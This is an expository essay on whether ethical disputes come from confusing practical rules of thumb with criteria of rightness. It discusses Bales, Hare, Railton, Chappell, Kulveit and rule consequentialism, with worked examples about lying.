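# Is ethical disagreement mostly a confusion between practical rules of thumb and ideal moral standards?

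## What the claim says and how to test it

Ethical disputes rarely end in agreement, and some philosophers and essayists think many of them rest on a simple confusion. On this view, one person states a useful rule of thumb, another states what ultimately makes acts right, and both believe they are answering the same question.

An argument about a small lie shows the pattern. After a concert, a friend tells the soloist that she sang beautifully, although she was flat all evening. Owen sees nothing wrong with this. He says lies are wrong because of the harm they do, and this one did none. Ruth says nobody should lie to friends, even to be kind, because people are poor judges of which lies are kind, and a singer who finds out will never trust her friends' praise again. Ruth is giving advice, while Owen is explaining what makes lies wrong, so both may be right. Someone who never lies to friends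 may well do less harm than someone who tries to pick out the harmless lies one at a time.

But Ruth may mean that the compliment was wrong even if the soloist never learns the truth and everyone is happier for it. In that case she and Owen do disagree, and distinguishing advice from explanation will not reconcile them. How much ethical disagreement is confusion depends on how often people in Ruth's position mean only to give advice.

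### What makes an act right, and how to decide

Philosophers call a statement like Owen's a criterion of rightness, which is an account of what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can use it to decide what to do. A decision procedure is a method that a person should use to decide what to do, and Ruth's rule is part of one. Act consequentialism is a criterion of rightness on which an act is right if and only if no available act has better consequences. Utilitarianism is the version that counts only welfare. Rival views in deontology, on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences, are also criteria of rightness.

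Julia Driver points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) that adding the words "try to" turns any criterion into a decision procedure, though it may be a bad one. "Try to do whatever has the best consequences" is probably poor guidance in ordinary life, and a consequentialist can say so on consequentialist grounds, because the criterion can also be used to judge procedures. Driver traces explicit discussion of the distinction between criteria and decision procedures at least as far back as Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century, and Eugene Bales gave utilitarians its standard modern statement in 1971.

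Some philosophers tie moral standards more closely to practical decision-making. R. M. Hare held that the purpose of moral principles is to guide action. Holly Smith has named and analysed the "Useability Demand", on which a moral principle is acceptable only if people can use it to make decisions. Some consequentialists hold that the right act is trying to maximise the good, so anyone who follows that procedure meets the criterion of rightness. On such views, a principle that nobody could use fails as a moral principle, even if it is meant only as a criterion.

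Psychologists who study decisions make a similar distinction but add a third category. Descriptive claims are about how people judge, normative claims are about how they ideally should judge, and prescriptive claims are about what advice helps people get closer to that ideal. In *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, Jonathan Baron (2012) assigns descriptive claims to empirical psychology, normative claims to philosophy and prescriptive claims to engineering.

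An experiment described in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, 1988) illustrates all three. In it, 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between two treatments. Of every 100 people who had treatment A, 90 survived the treatment and 38 were alive after five years. All 100 survived treatment B, but only 26 were alive after five years. 61% of subjects preferred B when the figures were given as deaths, compared with 37% when the same figures were given as survivals. The descriptive finding is that the wording affects the choice. The normative claim is that it shouldn't, since the information is identical. The prescriptive proposal is to show people both versions at once. Its effect depends on human psychology, and subjects who saw both still chose much as if they had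 seen only the deaths.

Bell and colleagues add that each kind of claim has its own test. A descriptive model must fit observed choices, a normative model must be an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, and a prescriptive model must help people decide better. An objection to one may therefore not apply to another. For example, the fact that people lie constantly is no objection to a norm against lying. But if a norm is too hard for most people to apply, that may be a decisive objection to giving it as advice.

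Normative standards can be self-defeating when people use them as advice. Baron's example is maximising expected utility, which means choosing the option whose possible outcomes are best when weighted by their probabilities. Calculating this takes time, and the lost time may outweigh the benefit of a better choice. A heuristic, a simple rule that takes little effort and usually gives good results but sometimes fails, can then do better by the standard's own measure. Baron also describes the opposite case, in which asking which option has the best overall outcome for everyone is quicker than weighing several principles against one another. Whether a standard makes good advice is a factual question, and the answer depends on the decision. The ideal standard behind a heuristic is the verdict that would be correct with full information and no limits on thought.

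### Chappell's fake theories

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, has used the distinction to argue against a popular way of attacking moral theories. Applied to Owen, the attack is as follows.

1. Owen's theory implies that people ought to tell a comforting lie when it does more good than the truth.
2. That sounds bad, and we should not want people to be disposed to tell comforting lies.
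3. Therefore Owen's theory is false, and dangerous as well.

The conclusion does not follow without the further premise that we should want people to be disposed to do whatever is right, and Chappell gives three reasons to reject that premise. First, people also act on a disposition in cases that only look similar, so someone disposed to tell helpful lies will also tell harmful ones that seem helpful at the time. Second, people should be unsure which moral theory is true, and the gain if Owen is right may not justify the risk if some other credible view is right. Third, a true claim can sound bad because of what listeners think the speaker is implying. In Chappell's example, many people would hear the claim that saving one life would do more good than saving another as a sign of prejudice.

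Chappell then describes a set of "fake" moral theories that people invent by mistaking advice for theory. Fake virtue ethics is the recommendation to cultivate good character traits and act on them. Fake rule consequentialism is the recommendation to follow good rules instead of working out each case. Fake act consequentialism is the recommendation to calculate expected value case by case, regardless of how badly such calculations tend to go. He thinks this last recommendation is plainly foolish, and that act consequentialists have no reason to make it. The real theories make a different kind of claim. Real rule consequentialism, for example, is the view that an act is right if it is allowed by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. It implies that following those rules is right even when doing so plainly causes harm, which a person can deny while still recommending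 that people follow good rules.

Chappell compares following practical moral rules to catching a ball. A fielder should watch the ball rather than use Newton's equations, and this advice doesn't conflict with Newtonian physics. He likens a complete moral theory to a function that takes in every natural fact about a possible world and returns every moral fact about it. Nobody knows which possible world is the actual one, so no one can get practical advice from the function alone.

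The comparison is weaker on evidence. Physicists can check Newton's laws against where balls land, without relying on the advice given to fielders. Moral theorists have little to check against except considered reactions to cases, and "that sounds bad" may be such a reaction. Chappell has answered Ruth if she objects that we should not want people disposed to tell comforting lies. But she may instead object that this particular lie was wrong, even with every fact about it stipulated. That objection is the ordinary kind of evidence against a theory, and his answer does not address it. He also holds that objections based on contingent facts, such as the complaint that a theory is easy to abuse, cannot show a theory to be false. Anyone who shares Hare's view of what principles are for will reject that.

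### How much the confusion might explain

Three claims are easy to run together here, and they need different evidence.

A few good examples are enough to show that the confusion occurs, and some come even from professional philosophy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Driver describes Marcia Baron's reply to critics of impartial ethics. The critics assumed that anyone who wants impartial principles must also want people to be impartial in daily life, so that a mother could not favour her own child. But a rule that lets mothers favour their children can have an impartial justification.

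To say that this confusion explains most public moral argument is to make a claim about frequency. Chappell makes this claim, or one close to it, when he writes that people who discuss ethics on social media and public forums are almost always discussing recommended decision procedures, but he gives no count. To support the claim, someone would have to collect such arguments and sort them.

The confusion is much less likely to explain most disagreement among moral philosophers, and Chappell does not think it does. He thinks competent theorists already distinguish criteria from procedures. Utilitarians and Kantians who argue about what makes an act right are openly arguing about a criterion, and surveys still find philosophers divided. A subtler version of the claim may survive, because a philosopher who fully understands the distinction can still treat a reaction as evidence about criteria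 when it comes from years of following a good rule. Ruth's feeling that the compliment was wrong in itself could have that origin, and so could Owen's feeling that it was fine.

Jan Kulveit's essay *Deontology and virtue ethics as effective theories* (2022) goes further than Chappell. In physics, an effective theory is an approximation that works at one scale and leaves out the detail beneath. Kulveit proposes that deontology and virtue ethics are effective theories of consequentialism, suited to agents whose ability to foresee the consequences of their actions is very limited. On this proposal, the deontologist's only mistake may be to treat a good approximation as the fundamental theory. She can reply that two theories which usually agree approximate each other, so their agreement does not show which of them is the standard.

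### What a rule might approximate

Her reply raises the question of what a moral rule approximates, which is easy to miss when people talk of "rules of thumb". "Do not lie" could approximate at least three things, and what counts as the rule failing is different for each.

The rule against lying could approximate a particular criterion of rightness. For a utilitarian, the rule fails whenever a lie would produce more welfare than any alternative. A Kantian who also calls it a rule of thumb will think it fails in different cases, perhaps where a lie would not disrespect anyone's capacity to reason. So the two can agree that the rule is approximate but disagree about every exception.

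A rule of thumb could approximate the moral truth, whatever that turns out to be. Someone undecided between utilitarianism and Kantianism can still believe that the rule is usually correct. This belief doesn't depend on which theory is true, but it does assume that there is a moral truth, which the rule could get wrong.

Or the rule could approximate our own attitudes, as a short summary of how people react to lies when they have thought about them. The rule then fails when it departs from those reactions, and the reactions can't be mistaken because there is no further standard for them to match. Some philosophers take this view of moral theories in general. Driver reports a related contrast that Ronald Dworkin drew between a "natural model", on which intuitions are clues to moral truths as observations are to scientific ones, and a "constructive model", on which intuitions are parts of the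 theory people are building.

Chappell's comparison with Newton fits the first two readings but fits the third poorly, because the fielders' feelings don't affect where a ball lands.

### A test for the confusion

To find out whether a dispute is a confusion, we need a way to remove the confusion and see what disagreement is left. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) offers a method that adapts well to this. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. Suppose Sue said something false but believed it. One person says she did not lie. Another says she did, because they count any false statement as a lie. The two agree about everything Sue did and how bad it was, and disagree only about what "lie" means.

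Chalmers's "method of elimination" is to ban the contested word and ask the parties to state their disagreement without it. If they can, and the new disagreement is not itself about words, the original dispute had substance. If they cannot, it was probably verbal. Where the parties offer rival definitions, he gives each definition its own word, such as "freedom-1" and "freedom-2", and asks whether the parties still disagree about anything stated in those terms. He applies this to an old argument about when a belief is justified. One side requires good grounds that the believer is aware of, and the other requires a reliable method of reaching the truth. Some opponents in this argument may agree that each property goes with its own kind of "ought", one subjective and one objective, in which case they were very likely disputing about a word. Confusing advice with criteria is similar, since "you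 ought not to lie" can express either.

Adapted to ethics, the test has four steps.

1. Let the parties agree on the practical advice: what to do in ordinary cases, what to teach children, which habits to encourage.
2. Stipulate all the facts, including the effects of the act and the effects of people's being disposed to do it.
3. Ban the contested word, and give each party a separate word for what he or she meant by it.
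4. See what they still dispute.

The residual disagreement is whatever the parties still dispute after they agree on the practical advice and all the facts. Ruth and Owen might agree that people should not lie to friends. We then stipulate that the soloist never finds out her friend lied, that the soloist is happier, and that the friend becomes no more willing to lie again. Without using the word "wrong", Ruth and Owen must now say whether the friend owes the soloist anything and whether the friend should regret what she said. The dispute can end in four ways.

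| Result | What Ruth and Owen say at the end |
|---|---|
| It disappears | The friend has nothing to regret, and people should still avoid such lies, because they cannot know the facts that the example stipulates. |
| It shrinks | They agree about unasked-for compliments, but Ruth thinks the friend owes an apology if the soloist had asked for the truth. |
| It moves to the choice of ideal | Both treat "do not lie" as a shortcut, Owen to the least harm and Ruth to rules that everyone could accept. |
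| It is untouched | Ruth was never giving advice. She thinks the friend wronged the soloist, whatever the effects. |

The questions about regret and apology use moral words on purpose. Chalmers warns that his method breaks down when the parties run out of vocabulary, and ethics is one of his examples. Suppose a Kantian and a consequentialist dispute which acts are right. If they can't use "right", they will restate the dispute with "ought". If they can't use any moral words, they can say nothing more, though they still disagree. Chalmers calls this a bedrock dispute, a real one that no more basic terms can clarify. He relies on intuition to judge that such disputes are real, and admits that he has no conclusive argument against philosophers who deny that some concepts are more basic than others. So silence at the fourth step proves little about whether the parties still disagree. If they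 give the same answers about regret, blame and apology, the dispute is over. If they could express what divides them only with synonyms of the banned word, it counts as residual disagreement.

The result also applies to the people arguing, not to the topic as a whole. Chalmers says the dispute over free will may be verbal for some pairs of philosophers and not for others. Whether the argument over kind lies is a confusion likewise depends on who is arguing, because only some people who say "never lie to friends" are giving advice.

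### Other ways to explain disagreement away

Philosophers were explaining away moral disagreement long before this claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* collects many of their explanations. Some conflicts are only apparent. When one society accepts polygamy and another condemns it, both may be applying the same deeper principle to different circumstances. Other conflicts come from disagreement about non-moral facts, as when people dispute the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. Self-interest, prejudice, weak imagination and too little systematic reflection may account for more. Derek Parfit added that secular moral reasoning is young, so its practitioners' lack of agreement should not yet worry anyone.

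These explanations imply different ways to resolve ethical disagreement. If people disagree about the facts, information should help. If they are biased, disinterested judges should converge. If Parfit is right, time will resolve the disagreement. Confusion between advice and criteria should be the easiest to resolve, since drawing that one distinction ought to be enough. If people still disagree after drawing it, their dispute needs another explanation.

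A recent rival explanation attributes political disagreement to different beliefs about who is at risk of harm. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, by Womick, Kubin and colleagues, reports twelve studies, which had more than 6,000 participants according to the University at Buffalo (2026). Liberals tended to divide the world into very vulnerable and not very vulnerable groups, while conservatives saw people as about equally vulnerable. These assumptions predicted moral judgments and charitable behaviour. They also usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than moral foundations theory, which attributes that link to different basic values. Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, told the University at Buffalo that the two sides' underlying values are not that different. If so, much public argument would be settled at the second step of the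 test, where the parties agree on the facts, and confusion about rules would explain less of it. But the studies also asked about harm to the environment and the divine, and how easily someone can harm the divine is not a plain question of fact.

*The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* (2025) gives a related example, the claim that Covid-19 lockdowns were an overreaction. The claim is phrased as a factual statement, but people accept or reject it partly because of how they rank freedom against public health. Even the purely factual part may be impossible to settle if it concerns the distant past or the future. Philosophers can stipulate such facts in their examples, which is one reason a dispute may look smaller there than in real life.

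People who mean different things by a word may still disagree, which complicates the charge that they are talking past each other. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagine that "right" tracks the greatest happiness on Earth but obedience to certain duties on another planet. People on both planets use the word to decide what to do. If a visitor from Earth and a host argue about whether a lie was right, they seem to disagree, although on some theories of meaning their words refer to different things. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that such disagreement is possible because people are often negotiating, without saying so, how a word should be used. If Ruth wants "lie" to cover technically true but misleading compliments, she may be trying to get people to disapprove of them as they do of other lies. Banning the word "lie"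 from the argument would reveal that aim without making it trivial.

Some disagreements may persist after all of these treatments. Philosophers call a moral disagreement radical if it would persist in the best circumstances that human inquirers could hope for, and a much-discussed candidate involves insults. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attribute the higher rate of some kinds of violence among white people in the American South to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to small slights. They trace it to settlers from herding regions, where a reputation for retaliation protected a man's cattle from thieves. John Doris and colleagues tentatively argue that ignorance of non-moral facts does not explain the difference between South and North. Critics reply that neither side may have reflected enough. The history suggests that the attitude began as a heuristic and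 outlived its use, but someone who now believes that an insulted man is right to hit back may have no herd to protect and may not mean it as a rule of thumb.

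## Does a utilitarian have to calculate?

Utilitarians have relied on the distinction between criteria and decision procedures more than anyone else, because critics have long complained that nobody could live by their theory. Act utilitarianism is act consequentialism that counts only welfare, and it counts everyone's, however distant in space or time. Anyone applying it directly would have to predict the effects of every available act on every creature that can feel, for all time.

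Critics add that trying to calculate would do harm. *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) collects their reasons. People would take far too long over decisions, and when the consequences were uncertain, they would tend to predict whatever suited them. They could not rely on one another's plans, because each person would constantly reconsider whether they could do better. Honesty, promise-keeping and friendship would suffer too. These effects would lower well-being, so act utilitarianism seems to imply that people should not use it to make decisions.

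### Bales's reply

Bales (1971) answered in *Act-utilitarianism* that such arguments confuse a criterion of right action with a decision procedure. He repeated this answer in a Polish journal article, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), or "What do we expect of act-utilitarianism?", which sorted the objections into three kinds.

The weak objection to requiring calculation before every act is practical. Someone who stops to compare the effects of saving a drowning man with those of leaving him has in practice chosen to leave him. The strong objection is that this requirement leads to an infinite regress. A person choosing between A and B has to calculate, but calculating is itself an act, C, with its own drawbacks. The person must then compare A, B and C, which is a further act, D, and so on.

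The generalised kind is about what would happen if everybody reasoned as a utilitarian. Richard Brandt imagined a Frenchman living in wartime England, where the government has asked people to heat their rooms to no more than 50°F. He expects nearly everyone to comply. A little extra gas will not affect the war, and he will be much more comfortable, so he heats his room to 70°F. If everyone in England reasoned this way, England would lose the war.

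Utilitarians usually replied that they follow rules of thumb, which save time. Critics answered that a utilitarian must still decide, case by case, whether to follow the rule, and the regress starts again. Bales thought both sides made the same mistaken assumption.

1. One thing people want from an ethical theory is a criterion. Socrates was after this kind of answer when he asked Euthyphro what piety is.
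2. Another thing they want is a decision procedure that works with what they can know at the time.
3. A theory can supply the first without the second. "An act is right if and only if it is right" is true, and no help to anyone.
4. Act utilitarianism, as its defenders usually state it, is a criterion. Accepting it does not commit anyone in advance to estimating and comparing consequences.
5. So two things may be true together: right acts are the ones with the best consequences, and estimating consequences is a poor way to find them. The objections count against a procedure and leave the criterion alone.

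Bales admits he does not know how a utilitarian can identify the best act in every case. He advises looking at which methods have worked in similar situations. He also points out that critics who call a utilitarian procedure self-defeating are judging it by how often it picks out the acts that utilitarianism counts as right, so their complaint depends on utilitarianism's own criterion of rightness. He compares this criterion to Newton's laws. A man in a burning building who stopped to calculate whether he would survive a jump from the first floor would die in the flames, but nobody concludes from this that the laws are useless.

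Some utilitarians had encouraged the confusion. J. J. C. Smart, for example, wrote that act utilitarianism was meant to provide a method of deciding what to do. Bales saw no reason for later utilitarians to repeat the mistake.

The case of the Frenchman is harder to dismiss. If his reasoning is a decision procedure, the lost war is a good argument against teaching it. The utilitarian criterion also doesn't imply that everyone may turn up the heating, since the extra gas is harmless only while few people use it. But Brandt also objected to the verdict that the Frenchman may keep warm when he is the only one doing it and his neighbours shiver. Bales doubted that the criterion permits this, and conceded that if it does, Brandt has found a serious defect. It does permit it, because one warm room makes nobody worse off. Bales's distinction does not answer this objection, because the objection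 is to the criterion itself.

### A sum about lying

A rule that is sometimes wrong can do better than trying to do what is best each time, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Owen, who thinks lies are wrong because of the harm they do, has a hundred chances to lie. On ten of them the lie would do good, worth +5, and on the other ninety it would do harm, worth -5. Not lying is worth 0. Owen judges each case correctly 80% of the time.

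If he lies whenever lying seems beneficial, he tells 8 of the 10 helpful lies and 18 of the 90 harmful ones, because he misjudges 20% of each.

| Policy | Helpful lies told | Harmful lies told | Total | Right acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never lie | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Lie whenever it seems beneficial | 8 | 18 | -50 | 80 |
| Judge perfectly | 10 | 0 | +50 | 100 |

On average, Owen gains 0.10 × 0.80 × 5 = 0.40 per occasion and loses 0.90 × 0.20 × 5 = 0.90, a net loss of 0.50. With accuracy *p*, the net result is 5*p* - 4.5, so case-by-case judgement beats never lying only if he is right more than 90% of the time. His judgement is fairly good, but harmful lies are so much more common than helpful ones that most of the lies he thinks helpful are harmful. Out of 100 occasions, a lie seems helpful to him on 26, but it would actually help on only eight of those, or about 31%.

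One lie in ten is still right by the act-utilitarian criterion. If Owen never lies, he acts wrongly on those occasions, but on act-utilitarian grounds he should keep to his rule anyway.

We can also use the sum to answer a question Smart asks in his half of Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism*. He asks why anyone who cares about human happiness should stick to a rule when he knows that breaking it would do more good. Smart calls sticking to it "rule worship". This is a strong objection when the person does know, but Owen only believes that a particular lie would help, and he is usually wrong when he believes it.

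The right advice depends on the numbers. If each helpful lie were worth +50, perhaps because it prevented a serious injury, lying case by case would yield 4.00 - 0.90 = 3.10 per occasion, and a flat ban would be a bad rule. Bias strengthens the case for a ban. With the original values, even if Owen never missed a helpful lie, he would do harm overall if he mistook more than one in nine harmful lies for helpful ones. If he knew his error rate, he could reach the rule by calculation, since a lie with a 31% chance of helping is not worth telling. Someone has to estimate the figures, but Owen doesn't have to do it himself or at the moment of decision.

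Calculation can also backfire when it is accurate. Williams, who wrote the other half of the book, describes a conflict in which one side will always take the least bad step that prevents the worst outcome. An opponent who knows this can keep raising the stakes. People with a settled habit of holding back, even at some loss, have a better chance of containing the conflict.

### Hare's two levels

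R. M. Hare made this division of labour the centre of his moral theory. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) distinguishes intuitive thinking, which applies fairly simple principles learned in childhood and from experience, from critical thinking, which selects those principles and settles conflicts between them. He describes two imaginary characters who each think in only one of these ways. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, so he can work out the best act at once and needs no rules. The "prole", whom Hare names after the lower class in Orwell's *1984*, cannot think critically at all and must get all his principles from other people. Everyone resembles each to some degree and at different times. Hare thinks philosophers cannot say when a person should think like one or the other, because the answer depends on how far that person can trust their own judgement.

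Hare holds that the right act is whatever the archangel would choose. His argument that the archangel is a utilitarian starts from the logic of moral words. Anyone who calls an act right must be willing to say the same of every exactly similar case, including those in which they are in the position of someone else involved. Hare thinks that nobody could accept this unless the act was best, all in all, for everyone. On his account, the best everyday principles are therefore those whose acceptance brings people's actions closest to the archangel's.

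Hare dislikes the phrase "rules of thumb" for these principles because an engineer or a navigator can drop a rule of thumb without a qualm, while a well brought-up person can't drop honesty that way. He imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Germany in his luggage. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, he lies, quite sure that he ought to, and still feels guilty. He thinks he would be a worse man if he felt nothing. Eggleston makes a similar point with the example of a shopper who wants the tastiest tomato. The shopper may use colour and firmness as signs of taste and not care about them otherwise. Utilitarians who defend everyday morality, by contrast, want people to care about honesty for its own sake, because people who do so lie less in the cases where lying does harm.

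If Hare is right, people's discomfort with utilitarian verdicts is weak evidence that the verdicts are wrong. Critics often describe a sheriff who can do the most good by hanging an innocent man and is certain that nobody will find out. Hare replies that our intuitions are sound because they work in common cases, so they will naturally conflict with utilitarian verdicts in rare ones. He compares people who reject a principle because of such examples with drivers who refuse to wear seat belts because belts make a few crashes worse. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe crashes and raise it in 5%, a sensible driver wears one.

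This defends the rule against killing the innocent better than it defends the verdict on the sheriff. Hare's theory and the theory that hanging an innocent man is wrong whatever good it does both predict that decent people will recoil from the hanging, so their recoil doesn't favour either theory. Hare therefore has to rely on the argument from the logic of moral words, which many philosophers reject.

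### Railton's devoted husband

If people value honesty or friendship only because these serve the general good, they seem to value them in the wrong way. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, tries to show that a consequentialist can be a real friend. He calls act consequentialism "objective" when it serves as a criterion of right action and "subjective" when people use it as a decision procedure.

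Railton's first example is a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. A professional tells him to think about the play itself. Once he learns to do this, he enjoys playing and wins more often. He hasn't deceived himself about wanting to win, and he would have dropped the new attitude if his game had got worse.

Juan's devotion to his wife, Linda, has the same structure. When a friend asks why he does so much for her, Juan says that he loves her. Asked about all the needier people he could help, he says that the world is better for having relationships like theirs, and that nobody could have one while always asking who was most in need. He does not look after Linda for the sake of the general good, but he would live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition on Juan's motives. His term for someone who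 meets it and is committed to living in whatever way does the most good is "sophisticated consequentialist". Such a person can also escape the regress that Bales described, by forming the habit of giving more thought to decisions when more seems to be at stake.

In Railton's harder version of the case, Juan and Linda live apart and usually meet every other week. One week she sounds low, and he pays for an extra trip to see her. Juan knows that the fare would have done more good helping Oxfam dig a well in a drought-stricken village, even after counting Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt. Railton thinks Juan acts wrongly but should still be the kind of man who makes the trip, because a Juan who could stay at home might be colder and more cynical, and do less good over his life.

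Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object to Railton that relationships differ in the conditions that govern them as well as in people's motives. Taking the general good out of Juan's motives is therefore not enough if it still determines whether he stays with Linda. Railton anticipated a similar objection and asked critics to show that the condition would damage the marriage. Most people's devotion has limits, and might end if the other person turned cruel. Juan's limit is unusual because it depends on the needs of strangers, and Linda might reasonably mind that.

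### Kulveit's comparison with physics

Jan Kulveit extends the argument from single rules to whole moral traditions, proposing that deontology and virtue ethics are effective theories of consequentialism. People can rarely work out the effects of one act, but they can estimate what usually happens when many people follow a rule, and check the estimate against experience. Deontology rules out kinds of act that usually go badly. Virtue ethics deals with a different limit, which is that people leave most important decisions to their future selves. Each act therefore affects both the world and the character they will bring to those decisions. Kulveit thinks the effect on character is often larger.

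He compares this with the way physicists keep using older theories. Quantum mechanics gives a deeper account of molecules, but researchers still simulate them with basically Newtonian models, because these give the best results for the computing power available. Physicists also add small corrections from general relativity to Newtonian equations. Sometimes one theory is a limiting case of another, and the broader theory shows when the narrower one is safe to use. In Kulveit's comparison, consequentialism is the broader theory. A bizarre example in which honesty leads to disaster then shows where the rule stops working, just as Newton's laws stop working at very high speeds, but it is no reason to abandon the rule in ordinary life.

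The practical lesson is to distrust a clever argument for breaking a sensible rule. Kulveit was writing for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and he took his examples from their movement. Some people, alarmed by progress in AI, had suggested extreme acts, which he likens to sabotaging other people's work. Others wondered whether to give up having children, or converted the price of ice cream into lives saved. Organisers of local groups might give newcomers more or less time depending on how likely they were to become committed members. Kulveit thinks a longer calculation would usually reverse these conclusions, because sabotage destroys cooperation and provokes a response, miserable people do less good, and the most valuable newcomers would refuse to talk to an organiser whose motives they understood.

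Kulveit acknowledges that rules and virtues fail too, and that ethics has no worked-out theory of when to use which. He thinks the people most at risk of short-sighted calculation may not notice it, because he was most prone to it himself when consequentialism seemed to him the only sensible theory. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, he saw some evidence that such calculation had contributed to the failure, or at least to the rationalisations of FTX's leaders, though he called the connection with his essay weak.

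The comparison with physics has the same weakness as Chappell's comparison with catching a ball. Astronomers could tell from Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory was the approximation, but moral theorists have nothing similar to measure. Experience can test whether honesty promotes welfare, for example by showing that liars lose their friends' trust, but it can't show that welfare is what honesty is for. Hare says that a Kantian could adopt his two levels and choose everyday maxims by how closely they match what an archangel would do by applying Kant's principle directly. The comparison gives no reason to prefer Kulveit's version to this Kantian one.

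### Secrecy, publicity and guidance

Williams uses the gap between the criterion and everyday thinking as an objection to utilitarianism. He argues first that an act utilitarian can't allow much of a gap. Act utilitarians hold a distinctive view about which acts are right, and utilitarians care about that question only in order to decide what to do. If they still welcome other ways of thinking wherever these do more good, Williams sees nothing to stop them from giving up utilitarian thinking entirely. "Utilitarianism's fate is to usher itself from the scene", he writes, and he thinks that what is left should not be called utilitarianism.

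The first argument overlooks that people also use judgements of rightness to assess past acts and, as Bales said, to choose between rules. Railton accepts the second possibility and denies that it is a problem. He imagines an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity whenever people fail to think like Kantians. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton thinks this shows only that a theory can be true when people should not believe it.

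Williams's political version of the objection is harder to answer. If utilitarian officials choose rules for a public that accepts those rules for non-utilitarian reasons, they resemble colonial administrators, and Williams thinks they would have to manipulate the people they govern. Blame raises the same problem on a smaller scale. It works on people who think about whether they deserve it, and it backfires when it seems unfair, so people who care only about whether blame works have to hide their motive when they blame others.

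Hare's view requires no such elite, because the same person thinks at both levels. Richard Yetter Chappell likewise holds that a consequentialist can refuse to violate people's rights, even when a violation seems best, while understanding that the reason to refuse is that refusing has good effects. Owen could publish his sum about lying and the advice would still be good, because nobody can tell from the figures which ten lies would help. The risk is that some readers would remember only that some lies are right.

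For people who find this double attitude hard to grasp, Chappell suggests deontic fictionalism. A deontic fictionalist believes that deontology is false but acts and speaks as if it were true, much as some Christian philosophers practise a religion they do not literally believe. When fictionalists say it is wrong to push one man in front of a trolley to save several others, they silently add "according to the fiction of deontology". Chappell himself prefers to follow the rules without the pretence. Fictionalism brings back some of the concealment that worried Williams, since a listener who doesn't know about the silent qualification will take the speaker for a deontologist. Chappell thinks that stating utilitarianism literally may mislead many audiences more, because they will hear it as encouragement to calculate naively.

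Some philosophers, including John Rawls, think moral principles must be open. For a whole theory, this means roughly that people must always be able to recognise that it is true and teach it publicly without violating it. Railton replies that this begs the question against consequentialism, because it exempts the acts of adopting and teaching a theory from being judged by their consequences. He adds that a demon could make any decision procedure harmful, for example by increasing abuse whenever people obeyed Kant. His reply will satisfy people who regard teaching a theory as an act like any other, but not those who think people are entitled to know the principles by which others judge them. Eggleston grants that act utilitarianism probably cannot be the whole of a society's public morality once its own defenders reject it as a decision procedure.

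A simpler objection is that a criterion can't guide people if nobody can apply it. Bales and Railton answer that it guides people indirectly, by setting the standard for choosing rules and habits. But choosing rules by their effects also requires predictions. Eggleston mentions Hitler's ancestors, who could not have known that having children would help to cause the Holocaust. Smart assumed that the effects of most acts fade with time, but admitted that he did not know how to prove it. People can learn from experience what usually follows soon after a lie, but much less about what a habit of honesty does over centuries. If utilitarians don't know the long-run effects of acts, they don't fully know those of rules either, and should be less confident even in the advice to follow rules. This uncertainty does not make the criterion false unless one accepts the Useability Demand that Holly Smith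 analysed.

### Rules inside the criterion

So far, every rule has been a decision procedure, and the criterion of rightness has included only welfare. Rule consequentialists include rules in the criterion too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes an early statement by George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that although the rule serves the good of mankind, "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". Hare could accept that sentence as advice for most occasions, whereas a rule consequentialist accepts it as part of what makes acts right.

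Suppose that a flat rule against lying is the rule whose general acceptance would do the most good. Act and rule consequentialists will then give Owen the same advice and agree on every figure in his sum. They will still disagree about the ten helpful lies. The act consequentialist thinks Owen acts wrongly by not telling them, while the rule consequentialist thinks he would act wrongly by telling them. Anyone who calls the rule "only a decision procedure" sides with the act consequentialist, so distinguishing decision procedures from moral standards is not a neutral way to clear up confusion here.

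Act consequentialists have two standard objections to rule consequentialism. Railton says it could require people to follow the best rules even when nobody else does and the results are terrible. Smart reports an argument by David Lyons that the view collapses into act utilitarianism. Whenever breaking a rule would do the most good, a better rule would include that exception, and once the rules include every such exception, they require exactly the same acts as act utilitarianism.

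Brad Hooker answers both objections in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). He judges a code of rules by what would happen if nearly everyone came to accept it, including the effort of teaching it. Children could not learn a code with endless exceptions, and adults could not trust one another to apply it, so the best code stays fairly simple and does not collapse. It would also require people to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules. On rule worship, Hooker says the charge applies only to someone who starts from a commitment to maximising the good, and he does not. He argues instead that rule consequentialism fits the moral convictions people hold after careful reflection better than its rivals do, and that it unifies those convictions under one principle. The theory is appealing in the Frenchman's case because a rule consequentialist can say that he acts wrongly, since the best rule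 for wartime heating would require everyone to put up with some of the cold.

An act consequentialist can explain these convictions differently. People raised on good rules will feel that breaking them is wrong even when it isn't. Railton says the sense that Juan was right to visit Linda may really be a reaction to the sort of man who could have stayed at home and written a cheque. Rule consequentialists also have to explain why rules get special treatment. Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, suggests that if concern for human happiness dominates the moral point of view, the test of utility should apply directly to everything, including motives. On that view, Juan can have the best available motive and still do the wrong thing.

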